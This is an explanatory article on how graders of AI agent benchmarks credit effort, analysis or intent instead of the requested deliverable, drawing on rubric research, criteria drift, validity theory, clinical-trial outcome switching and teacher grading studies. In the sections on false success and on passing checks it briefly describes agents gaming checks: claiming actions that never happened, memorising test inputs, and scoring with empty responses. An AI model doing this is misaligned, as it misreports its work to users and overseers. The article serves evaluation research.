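# When graders reward effort or intent instead of the requested deliverable

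## The requested deliverable and three things graders reward in its place

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running code, filling in forms or making bookings. To measure how well an agent works, developers give it a batch of tasks, and a grader decides whether it succeeded at each one. The share of tasks it succeeds at is its success rate. Companies use this rate to choose between agents, and developers use it to decide what to improve. Both assume that a success means the user would have got what they asked for. That assumption fails when a grader counts other kinds of good work as success and the result is still reported as a success rate.

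In an invented example, a user gives an agent a workbook of sales orders and asks it to delete the duplicate orders and add totals by region. The request is clear, and the agent has permission to edit the file. The agent reads the order sheet, finds 14 duplicates and explains the right formula for the totals. Then it asks "Shall I apply this?" and the run ends. The workbook still contains the duplicates and has no regional totals.

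A sensible grader could still give this run a good mark. One might credit the analysis because the agent got the hard parts right, telling true duplicates from repeat orders and choosing a formula, and the rest is a minute's typing. Another might credit the effort, since the log shows the agent going through every sheet and comparing order numbers with dates and amounts, which is more care than many people would take. A third might credit the intent, because deleted rows can be hard to recover and asking before deleting them seems like the right instinct. These remarks are all true of the run, but they don't establish whether the workbook is now 14 rows shorter and contains a table of totals.

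An agent can also show good analysis, effort or intent without the other two. Analysis is about whether the agent's conclusions are right, effort is about how much work it did, and intent is about what it was trying to do and why it stopped. An agent can search every sheet and report 11 duplicates when there are 14, or it can spot all 14 at a glance. It can also properly ask for permission without having understood the data. Runs that produce the deliverable tend to show all three qualities, so a grader who has mostly seen good runs may not find out for a long time which one the marks depend on.

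The agent in the example did not mislead anyone. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed runs from simulated customer-service tasks by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. Another 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted it could not finish, handed the customer over, or asked something like "shall I proceed?" The remaining 361 were ambiguous. The workbook run fits the honest failure category, so if it is recorded as a success, the grader made the mistake.

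### What a grader has in front of it

The *deliverable* is the concrete result the request names. Here it is the workbook with the duplicates removed and the totals in place, and in other tasks it might be a completed booking or a correct answer. The *trajectory* is the record of the agent's actions, observations and written reasoning during the run. It usually includes, near the end, a *self-report*, which is the agent's own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

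A *grader* is the person, program or language model that assigns the score. A language model in this role is a *judge model*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest kind as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is any material that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. If x is the trajectory and the workbook is in neither x nor C, the verdict can depend on the workbook only through what the trajectory records about it. This limit explains the interest in judge models that open files and query databases themselves.

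The information given to judge models varies a good deal. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, contrasts a judge given only the goal and the final answer with one given every thought, tool call and observation. The workbook run fits one of the faults it lists, "premature_stop", which means the agent stopped before completing the task.

Many graders, human and machine, work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points or pass conditions. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as a weighted statement, in ordinary language, about the finished product. For the request "add a Total column to the Q3 sheet, and leave the other sheets unchanged", it gives three criteria: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet changes.

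An *endpoint check* is a fixed test of the final result, such as running a test suite or comparing cells with a reference. In SpreadsheetBench v2, a collection of spreadsheet tasks for agents, a workbook passes the endpoint check if every target cell matches a reference workbook and at least 99.8% of the cells that should stay the same are unchanged. An untouched order sheet would fail, however good the explanation. Such a check can give the wrong result if its reference is wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues had reviewer agents audit 19 tasks on which several models' attempts had prompted changes to the rubric, and the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of them. Those tasks had already shown signs of trouble, so the proportion is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

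An *outcome score* measures whether the requested result exists and is correct. A *process score* measures how well the agent worked, regardless of the result. Some graders report the two separately, as in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026).

Two rates describe how a grader errs. The *true positive rate* is the share of successful runs that it passes, and the *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that it passes. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 produce the deliverable, 25 stop like the agent with the workbook, and 15 fail in some cruder way. A grader who passes the 60 and the 25 has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 62.5% (25 of 40). That grader reports 85% success when the actual rate is 60%.

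Real false positive rates can also be high. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a judge model grade spreadsheets against rubrics that another session of the same model had written from the task and the source workbook. The judge passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs, defined as those in which fewer than 80% of the target cells matched the reference. It passed 29.5% with rubrics from their own method, which drafts criteria with a sample solution in view and revises them against attempted solutions. Leniency was by far the larger problem, since the judge failed only 2.6% of correct outputs with the first set of rubrics and none with the revised set. Many of the wrong outputs were presumably partly right, so these are not the rates at which a judge would pass an untouched file.

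### Validity

Exam designers have worried about this for a century under the name of validity. Shaw and Crisp (2011), in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, quote a 1927 statement that the problem is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". Later theorists asked instead whether the conclusions people draw from test scores are valid, which is the more useful question for agents. A score of eight out of ten for the workbook run might be a valid measure of skill at diagnosing spreadsheets, but not of whether the user's job got done, and readers can't tell from the number alone which of the two it measures.

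*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a chain: a phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Of the 445 articles on language-model benchmarks it reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two links in this chain for agents. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity holds when a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. The workbook task itself is sound, but passing the unedited file breaks outcome validity.

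*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This suggests testing what a grader is marking by changing one feature of the run and checking whether the mark changes. If the mark drops when the agent reports 11 duplicates instead of 14, the grader is crediting analysis. If it drops when the log shrinks to two quick steps, the grader is crediting effort, and if it drops when the agent stops without giving any reason, the grader is crediting intent. If the mark stays at eight when the agent makes the edit correctly, the score does not measure delivery.

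### What makes the change quiet

A *redefinition of success* is an unannounced change in what a grader counts as success, while the score keeps its old name. In the example of 100 runs, a developer could report that 60% of runs produced the deliverable and 85% showed sound analysis without misleading anyone. But if one report gave 60% as the "success rate" and the next gave 85%, readers couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or the grading standard had changed. A grader can make this change without noticing, by starting to give credit when the agent clearly knew how to do the task but didn't do it.

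Partial credit doesn't redefine the deliverable if the rubric declares it. Anthropic describes task scoring as weighted, where the combined points must reach a threshold, binary, where every check must pass, or a hybrid of the two. Suppose a published rubric gives three points for finding the duplicates, three for the right formula and four for the edited file. An agent that does the first two but doesn't deliver the file gets six out of ten, which accurately reports what it did. The score becomes a redefinition when somebody treats the six as a pass, or averages it with other marks and calls the result a success rate. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a score of 85% in their results means 85% of the maximum grade, not that 85% of tasks succeeded.

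Random grading error also inflates scores sometimes, so it is easy to confuse with redefinition. Suppose 10 of 100 runs deliver what was requested, and a careless grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, for good and bad runs alike. That grader passes 9 of the good runs and 9 of the 90 bad ones and reports 18%, without redefining the deliverable. The two problems differ in which bad runs pass. A careless grader passes failures of every sort, and different ones on a second grading, while a grader who rewards analysis passes the same well-argued failures each time. Agreement between graders is therefore weak reassurance, since they will also agree if they all think a correct diagnosis is good enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target.

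Much of the literature covers the opposite fault, where a result passes the literal check but defeats its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter, which might therefore hide things in the wrong cabinets. In the workbook example, a check that only counted rows and looked for a sheet called "Totals" would pass an agent that deleted any 14 orders and typed in made-up sums.

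*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents pass visible tests without meeting the specification. On 30 programming tasks, it subtracts the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on tests the agent can see, where both sets follow from the same specification. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. An agent can also pass without doing the requested work because a check is too weak, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from deliberate exploitation. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on a set of airline tasks, because the benchmark counted those responses as success on requests that were impossible by design.

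The two faults need different corrections. The natural advice for catching an agent that games a check is to look past the literal wording of the check to what the user wanted. But a lenient grader can use that advice to justify passing the workbook run, because what the agent meant to do was fine. Looking past the wording is still sometimes right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. In that case the grader has a result to weigh against the written check, whereas the workbook run offers only a proposal.

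### Where the change can enter

This error can start in the rubric, before any agent has run. A rubric for the workbook task might list "identifies the duplicates correctly" and "explains a suitable formula" but omit the saved file. A grader who applies it faithfully will pass the run even if the file is missing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) deliberately adds flaws to rubrics, including this one, which it describes as criteria that "grade an objective the task did not ask for".

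A grader can reach the wrong verdict even when the criteria are sound. For example, it may tick "duplicates removed" on a rubric because the agent showed exactly which rows to remove. Sometimes the instructions leave room for this mistake. Under a judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge answers TRUE or FALSE according to whether the agent completed the instruction, but is also told to consider whether the trajectory "follows logical steps". This need not do harm, since TRUE still depends on completion, but it adds a question about process to a verdict about outcome. Other prompts rule the mistake out, such as the one for spreadsheet tasks in *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which treats an unedited workbook as a failure however good the analysis.

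Even correct verdicts can add up to a misleading total. Suppose an agent never edits the spreadsheet it was asked to change. On a six-line rubric, it fails "duplicates removed" and "totals added" but passes on identifying the duplicates, choosing the formula, explaining it clearly and leaving all other cells intact. It scores four out of six, or 67%, and passes the last of those lines only because it made no edits.

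Finally, the standard can change after the first results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people writing criteria for a model's outputs, found that grading changed their criteria, and called this criteria drift. Although participants needed criteria to grade, they had to grade outputs to discover what their criteria were. Revision is therefore often legitimate, and the harm comes from comparing old and new scores under one name. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who adapts an existing benchmark to document the changes and report results on both versions.

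A grader can also start applying a criterion differently even though its wording hasn't changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift when it happens during training. The survey proposes to measure it on a fixed set of responses, as one minus the correlation between a criterion's current scores and its original ones. The measure has not yet been tested empirically. It would detect a grader who had started to rank runs differently, but not one who had started giving every run an extra point, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation at one.

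## How criteria come to ask for something other than the deliverable

Users rarely explain how to check the result they ask for. If a user asks to "delete the duplicate orders and add totals by region", the rubric writer has to decide whether two identical orders placed an hour apart are duplicates, and whether the totals need their own sheet. A rubric therefore normally contains more than the request. The rubric is flawed if a run can pass without delivering the result, or fail despite delivering it.

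### Where the target changes

Some criteria require something that nobody asked for. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives the example of a request for a haiku about winter. The rubric awards five points for at least five academic citations, five for a reference list in APA style, and none for the poem itself, so a response can get full marks without including a haiku.

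In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a published set of command-line tasks for agents, the instructions specified PostgreSQL but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected the mismatch in version 2.1. The extra requirement had made the grading too strict because it penalized agents that followed the instructions. In a rubric with points, an extra requirement can also make the grading too lenient. Suppose the workbook rubric gives two points out of ten for explaining the formula to the user, who never asked for an explanation. The agent that stopped at "Shall I apply this?" gets both points, while an agent that edits the file without comment gets neither.

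A criterion can also check for a surface sign, such as a heading, a keyword or a length, instead of the result. The guide calls such a rubric hackable. In its example, the user wants a recommendation, but the rubric awards five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages. A response could earn those ten points without recommending anything. *Who Validates the Validators?* reports a case from SPADE, a system that writes checks from a prompt. The task was to write product descriptions that said nothing negative, and one of SPADE's checks was a short program that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". A description mentioning that the handle snaps off would pass that check.

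Rubric authors can reasonably use such signs because graders can agree on them. The guide accepts a word count or a list of required sections to pin down a vague word like "clear". But when its researchers wanted to make a rubric hackable, they had a model rewrite criteria around section headers, length thresholds and keywords. A criterion of this kind can fix vagueness, but it can also introduce a proxy, depending on whether anything else in the rubric ties the points to the content.

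Criteria that ask for steps are hard to object to, because the steps usually lead to the result. But an agent can take every step on the list except the one that produces the result. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria for a tutoring task in which the response had to give a student feedback on an algebra error. A maths teacher's criterion required the response to say that the student had divided instead of subtracting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's criterion was "The response includes appropriate mathematical notation and step-by-step calculations". A response could meet this second criterion without mentioning the student's mistake.

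A list of steps in a rubric does no harm if the rubric also has a line for the result and gives it enough weight. The guide calls the defect "missing criteria" when no line covers a stated requirement, as when a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line and the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling. It calls the defect "miscalibrated weighting" when the line exists but counts for too little. Its example is a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. The rubric gives five points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, and one point for the recommendation, so a memo that recommends nothing can score 15 out of 16.

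### How easily a reviewer can spot each defect

The guide's taxonomy lists nine rubric defects, which its researchers derived from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. To test how each defect affects a rubric, they took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from Terminal-Bench and half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. For eight of the defects, they introduced the defect into half the criteria in each rubric and compared the result with the original on 17 measures. They repeated this on a smaller set with a quarter and three quarters of the criteria damaged, for 720 damaged rubrics in all. For the ninth defect, weighting, they moved points from core criteria to minor ones without changing the wording.

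The content validity ratio, an old measure from personnel testing, was the most responsive. A panel votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task. If *n* of *N* panellists vote that it is, the ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), which runs from −1 when none do to +1 when all do. The panel here was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by its standard deviation across rubrics. An effect beyond about 0.8 usually counts as large.

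| Defect | What is wrong | What changed when researchers added it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | A surface sign earns the points | Content validity ratio fell (*d* = −2.83) |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter or narrower than the request | Content validity ratio fell (*d* = −2.04) |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades another objective or assumes something false | Content validity ratio fell (*d* = −1.85) |
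| Missing criteria | No line covers a stated requirement | 7.3 fewer criteria on average, and the rest still looked sound |
| Non-atomic | One line bundles several requirements | 3.9 fewer criteria, and the rest looked more relevant (*d* = +1.50) |
| Redundant | Two lines score the same thing | 7.3 more criteria, with more duplication (*d* = +0.64) |
| Subjective language | Words like "clear" have no anchor | Relevance dipped slightly |
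| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact without a reference | Relevance dipped slightly |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can outweigh a core one | 16 of the 17 measures did not move |

A panel that reads a rubric line by line quickly notices a keyword test or an invented requirement. Three other judge models, from Anthropic and Google, gave similar results for the three largest effects. The drop was also larger in the GDPval rubrics, which describe finished documents, than in Terminal-Bench's technical checklists. For rigid criteria, the ratio fell by 0.87 in GDPval and 0.42 in Terminal-Bench.

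If a workbook rubric has no criterion for the saved file, a reviewer who checks the remaining criteria one at a time may find nothing wrong, because each can be relevant and well written. The rubric has fewer criteria, but only someone with the complete version would know that. The guide's manual test avoids this problem by having the reviewer list what the request requires, then look for a criterion that covers each item.

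Automatic detection looks less promising than the headline result suggests. A simple statistical classifier named the added defect correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the rubric. Opus also labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. But the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, which Opus was not given and which nobody has when reviewing a new rubric. The experiment also measured opinions of rubrics, not the grading of runs, so an effect of −2.83 doesn't show how many failed runs a hackable rubric would pass.

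The researchers also compared the experts' weights with the panel's votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could make this comparison, the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel thought less essential. Some of those disagreements may be the panel's mistakes, since its members were simulated experts and the rubrics were written by real ones.

### Criteria drift

The person writing the criteria can also change them after grading has begun. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed this criteria drift while testing EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for a model's outputs, writes several candidate checks for each one, and keeps the check that best matches the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners with experience building language-model products tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The default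 task used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence.

Criteria drifted for five of the nine participants. All five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and all five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two of them required entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't one, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entities were. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag from a tweet while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

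Grading first helped, because people discover their criteria by grading. One participant who did so found rules that were not in the prompt. Another, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. One participant who stuck to the original standard twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

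Nine people in one short session can't show how common drift is. But the researchers doubt that more time would have ended it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. Graders comparing agents might therefore settle on a different standard if they started with a different agent's runs.

Szymanski and colleagues studied this more directly by having five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs, and five language models write criteria in two stages. Each wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised or added to them after seeing three model responses.

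Some of the additions were real corrections. After a response recommended potentially harmful diets, one dietitian added a criterion ruling out paleo diets and carb cycling. But all the groups also began to write criteria based on features the responses already had. Before seeing the responses, the experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians averaged 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian wanted a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations.

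The language models went furthest in this direction, writing criteria that mostly described the responses they were shown. In one tutoring task, a teacher wanted the response to stop after the first step so that the student would do the rest. After seeing the responses, GPT-4o added a criterion that rewarded a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. A grader using that criterion would give credit for doing the work the teacher had left to the student.

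Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, where the criteria fit these responses too closely to be useful for others. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. The advice is sensible but untested, because the study did not check which set of criteria produced better grades. The study also used 2024 models with a minimal prompt, so current models may copy less of what they are shown.

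Some systems are now designed to rewrite criteria after seeing outputs. In *RARE* (2026), a training method for open-ended writing, a model looks for criteria on which every output for a query got full marks. It then compares the outputs and replaces some of those criteria with ones that distinguish between them. This is reasonable for ranking, since a criterion that every output fully meets can't help rank them. But each replacement keeps the old criterion's identifier and maximum points, so a total of 80 looks the same before and after the change even though it measures different things.

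### Learning or rationalisation

The case for revising criteria is strong because the first version of a rubric is often wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for a customer-service benchmark, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Leaving those tasks unchanged for consistency would mean continuing to mark correct work as wrong.

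People can adjust a standard to reach a verdict they already favour while feeling principled about it. *Constructed Criteria*, an article on job discrimination, reports three studies in which participants assessed male and female applicants for gender-stereotypical jobs. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, even though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. A grader who has just read a thoughtful, well-argued run might similarly decide that the real task was the diagnosis rather than the requested deliverable.

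Sometimes you can't tell from a changed criterion whether people learned something or rationalised. The two practitioners who went from "all proper nouns" to "most" might not be sure themselves why they did it. They may have noticed that the original criterion was too strict, since the prompt had asked for well-known entities that appear in a knowledge base like Wikipedia and hadn't mentioned proper nouns. Or they may have got used to what GPT-3.5 could manage.

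Other people can check how the grader handled the change in criterion. If the grader discloses the change, readers can decide whether the new criterion is closer to the request. If the grader also regrades every run with it, no agent benefits from a standard that wasn't applied to the others.

An open re-grade is an incomplete test, because a criterion fitted to one agent's habits will still favour that agent, just as a job requirement written around one applicant favours that applicant even when the employer applies it to everyone. Writing criteria before seeing the outputs protects against this, but graders then miss what they could have learned from the outputs. It seems better to do both, with one list written beforehand and a marked set of additions written afterward.

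Re-grading everything is expensive with human graders, who may not give the same answer twice anyway. A cheaper way to check whether ratings have shifted is to include the same item in each round. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, though the change was not statistically significant. Between rounds, the team had tuned its system to the first set of ratings, and the second batch of ideas appeared better. The improvement disappeared after they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings, so it may have come from the raters rather than the system.

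### What revised criteria do to published scores

Agent benchmarks keep their old runs, so researchers can measure how new criteria affect the scores of unchanged work. Liu (2026) did this in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* for τ²-bench, which tests agents on simulated customers. Release 1.0.0 of the benchmark substantively changed the evaluation criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but not the airline's policy or database. The changelog listed the task fixes but did not warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

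Liu regraded four older files of saved runs using the new criteria. The verdict changed in 77 of 800 simulations, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, even though the agents' behavior was the same. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-7-sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The new criteria may well be better, and Liu doesn't argue otherwise.

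Announcing a grading change lets readers see why scores moved, but it doesn't make the effect smaller. When τ²-bench corrected the grading code for its banking tasks, it warned users and published the scores before and after. The correction moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks, gave the revision a new version number, and charted the old and new results together. The largest gain was 12.1%, but some of the fixes dealt with changed software dependencies or tight resource limits, so not all of the gain came from better criteria.

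Re-grading can also go wrong. Liu found that τ²-bench's re-grading command misread four files of telecom runs and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed a result. Applying new criteria to every run is therefore a safeguard only if somebody checks which verdicts changed and why.

### The same problem in clinical trials

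Medical researchers have dealt with undeclared changes of target for much longer. Before a clinical trial starts, its investigators are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they later report different outcomes, they can pick ones that came out well by chance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with its registered plan.

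Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Investigators declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. Goldacre and colleagues counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons for one. They also declared the two outcomes they added to their own study after it began.

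In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) analysed trial teams' replies to their published correction letters. Some teams argued that the discrepancies were unimportant because the main result would not have changed. One pointed out that it had finalised its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. The reporting guidelines require investigators to declare any change made after the trial starts, whether or not they have seen the results by group. A grader who rewrites a rubric after reading the runs but before adding up the scores could offer the same defence, but it would be weaker because the runs already show which agents the new wording will help.

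## Why human graders give credit for effort and good intentions

A grader can also pass an undelivered task without changing the rubric. Checking whether the agent in the workbook example removed the 14 duplicates requires opening the file and comparing it with the original, while a quick scroll through the log is enough to see whether the agent worked hard. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing the switch, and here the easier question is how much work the agent did. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that mental shortcuts of this kind, called heuristics, serve mainly to reduce the effort of judging.

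### The effort heuristic

In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt named the shortcut of judging quality by effort. They ran three experiments in which people judged the same objects but heard different accounts of how long they took to make. In the first, some participants learned that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem, and others learned it was 18. The 18-hour group liked the poem more, rated its quality higher, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

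In the second experiment, participants saw two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half heard that the first took 4 hours and the second 26, and half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Participants who called themselves art experts seemed to rely on the stated hours as much as everyone else did.

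The third experiment tested whether people rely more on effort when quality is hard to see. Participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour, and were told that the last piece had taken a blacksmith either 110 hours or 15. Some saw that piece in high resolution and others in low. The longer time raised the ratings, especially among people who saw the low-resolution picture. Opening the workbook gives someone grading an agent the equivalent of the high-resolution picture.

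The evidence for the basic effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. A revised poem experiment on the recruitment site Prolific gave mixed results. The painting and poem results may have differed because everyone in the painting study saw two works that differed in the hours reportedly spent on them, which makes effort hard to ignore. Graders who compare two agents' runs side by side are in a similar position. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempts, and so no replication of the armour experiment, which matters most for graders.

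The effect also depends on what people believe good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. In a second version, they prompted these beliefs more subtly, by varying whether they asked first about the work's quality or the artist's talent. Both times, people inferred high quality from high effort only when the effort belief had been prompted. If rubrics have the same effect, a form that first asks whether the agent investigated thoroughly could skew the answers that follow.

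Effort can count against the maker. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had undergraduates rate 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity, and told them that the effort behind the drawings was high or low. They report an "effort-derogation effect", the reverse of what Kruger's team found with professional work.

### Teachers

Researchers have studied teachers for longer than any other graders. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) concluded that effort is a key element in school grades. Most of the surveys it reviewed from the previous two decades describe "hodgepodge" grading, in which teachers blend achievement with effort, behaviour, improvement and attitude. *Factors Influencing Grades Awarded by Teachers* (Bruce, 1995) cites a survey in which 88.3% of 827 teachers said grades should include effort. Only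 unit tests and announced quizzes got more support. In a smaller study Bruce describes, one teacher said, "A lot of times I grade on effort rather than outcome".

Researchers measure how much effort affects a grade by asking teachers to grade invented pupils whose achievement, effort and behaviour vary, because opinions about what should count don't show this. Randall and Engelhard did this with 2,400 teachers in a 2009 study and 342 in a 2010 one. In Brookhart and colleagues' summary of the results, achievement was the most important factor in both studies. Teachers in the first study dealt with effort and behaviour through feedback, while those in the second used them to decide borderline grades.

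Bruce gave 192 high-school teachers 32 profiles, each with a different combination of sex, effort, behaviour, ability and improvement in test scores. He compared the teachers' grades with the grades that the test scores alone implied. Ninety-three teachers departed from the test scores in fewer than five profiles. Among the other 99, the strongest influences were improvement and behaviour, so effort mattered less than the surveys suggest. But the profiles included test scores, and teachers may rely more on effort when they have to work out for themselves what a pupil has learned.

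Effort counts most when a pupil is close to a grade boundary or failing. Whitmer, in a dissertation on how teachers grade, found that they mostly follow their record books, where completed work is the dominant factor. When the total falls in a zone of "uncertainty or failure", they consider factors such as ability, effort and support at home, and effort weighs most. Brookhart and colleagues reviewed a study of 350 Chinese teachers, which also found that such factors mattered especially for borderline grades. In another study, of only 15 teachers, effort counted more when pupils had low ability or low achievement.

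Teachers also seem more willing to reward effort than to punish its absence. In an experiment by Manke and Loyd (1990), which Bruce describes, 89% of 106 teachers considered high effort when a profile mentioned it, and 48% considered low effort. The two profiles differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. *Beliefs and Influences About Grading Elicited From Student Performance Sketches* (Griswold, 1993) reports exceptions among 326 trainee and experienced teachers who graded sketches of pupils. Lower grades were more common for a girl with high effort and low aptitude, and for a boy with low effort and high aptitude.

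Giving credit for effort only in borderline cases can still raise a success rate considerably. Suppose 50 of 100 runs deliver the result, 35 clearly fail, and 15 come close without delivering. If graders pass 10 of those 15 because the agent tried hard, the reported rate rises from 50% to 60%. A spot check of a few runs might not reveal the problem, because the graders were strict about the other 85 runs and the sample could miss all 10.

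### The case for crediting effort, and the reply

Brookhart (1991), cited by Bruce, explains that teachers give credit for effort because they know people will use grades to make decisions. Raising a D to a C may let a pupil take part in an after-school activity, and giving a D instead of an F may keep a pupil from dropping out. Many teachers also consider it fair to count effort, because pupils have more control over how hard they work than over their ability or their home life.

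There is some evidence that giving credit for effort motivates pupils. *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016* (Brookhart, 2026) describes a comparison of two cohorts who took geometry with the same teacher. Homework counted for 15% of the grade in one cohort, while the other was graded only on exams. The first cohort completed more homework and scored higher on exams. With only two cohorts, other differences between them might explain the gap.

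In *Towards Measures of Different and Useful Aspects of Schooling*, Bowers (2019) argues that mixed grades are useful to schools because they capture teachers' perceptions of effort, participation and behaviour, which standardised tests leave out. Brookhart and colleagues report that grades are among the better predictors of who will drop out of school.

The usual reply is that nobody can tell what a grade means when it mixes achievement with effort. Bruce asks whether a B in algebra belongs to a pupil who knows a lot of algebra or to one who works hard. Three of the studies that Brookhart and colleagues list found correlations of 0.52 to 0.66 between school grades and standardised tests, so test scores account for about 27% to 44% of the variation in grades (the correlation squared). Effort is only part of the remainder, since courses and tests also cover different material, and both grades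 and test scores contain error.

A generous grade can also hurt the pupil it was meant to help. Kunnath and Suleiman (2018), in *Examining the Role of Poverty in Teacher Grading Decisions*, point out that when teachers let effort make up for low achievement, the school may not notice which pupils need more teaching. Likewise, a developer can't tell from an inflated success rate that the agent keeps stopping before it makes the edit.

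The fairness argument also assumes that teachers judge effort and behaviour by the same standard for all pupils. Rebora, in *Unequal expectations for behavior can affect grades*, reports on a 2019 study by Zimmermann and Kao in which teachers were more likely to give a below-average maths rating to Black pupils with weak nonacademic skills than to white pupils with similar skills and test scores.

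Many reformers therefore want schools to report work habits separately from achievement. In a 1999 survey of 307 teachers, most agreed, but they also said an ideal grade would include things like effort. Training may not quickly change how teachers grade. Brookhart describes a year-long course for 15 teachers that aimed to take effort and behaviour out of academic grades. The teachers made some changes but sometimes went back to their old methods.

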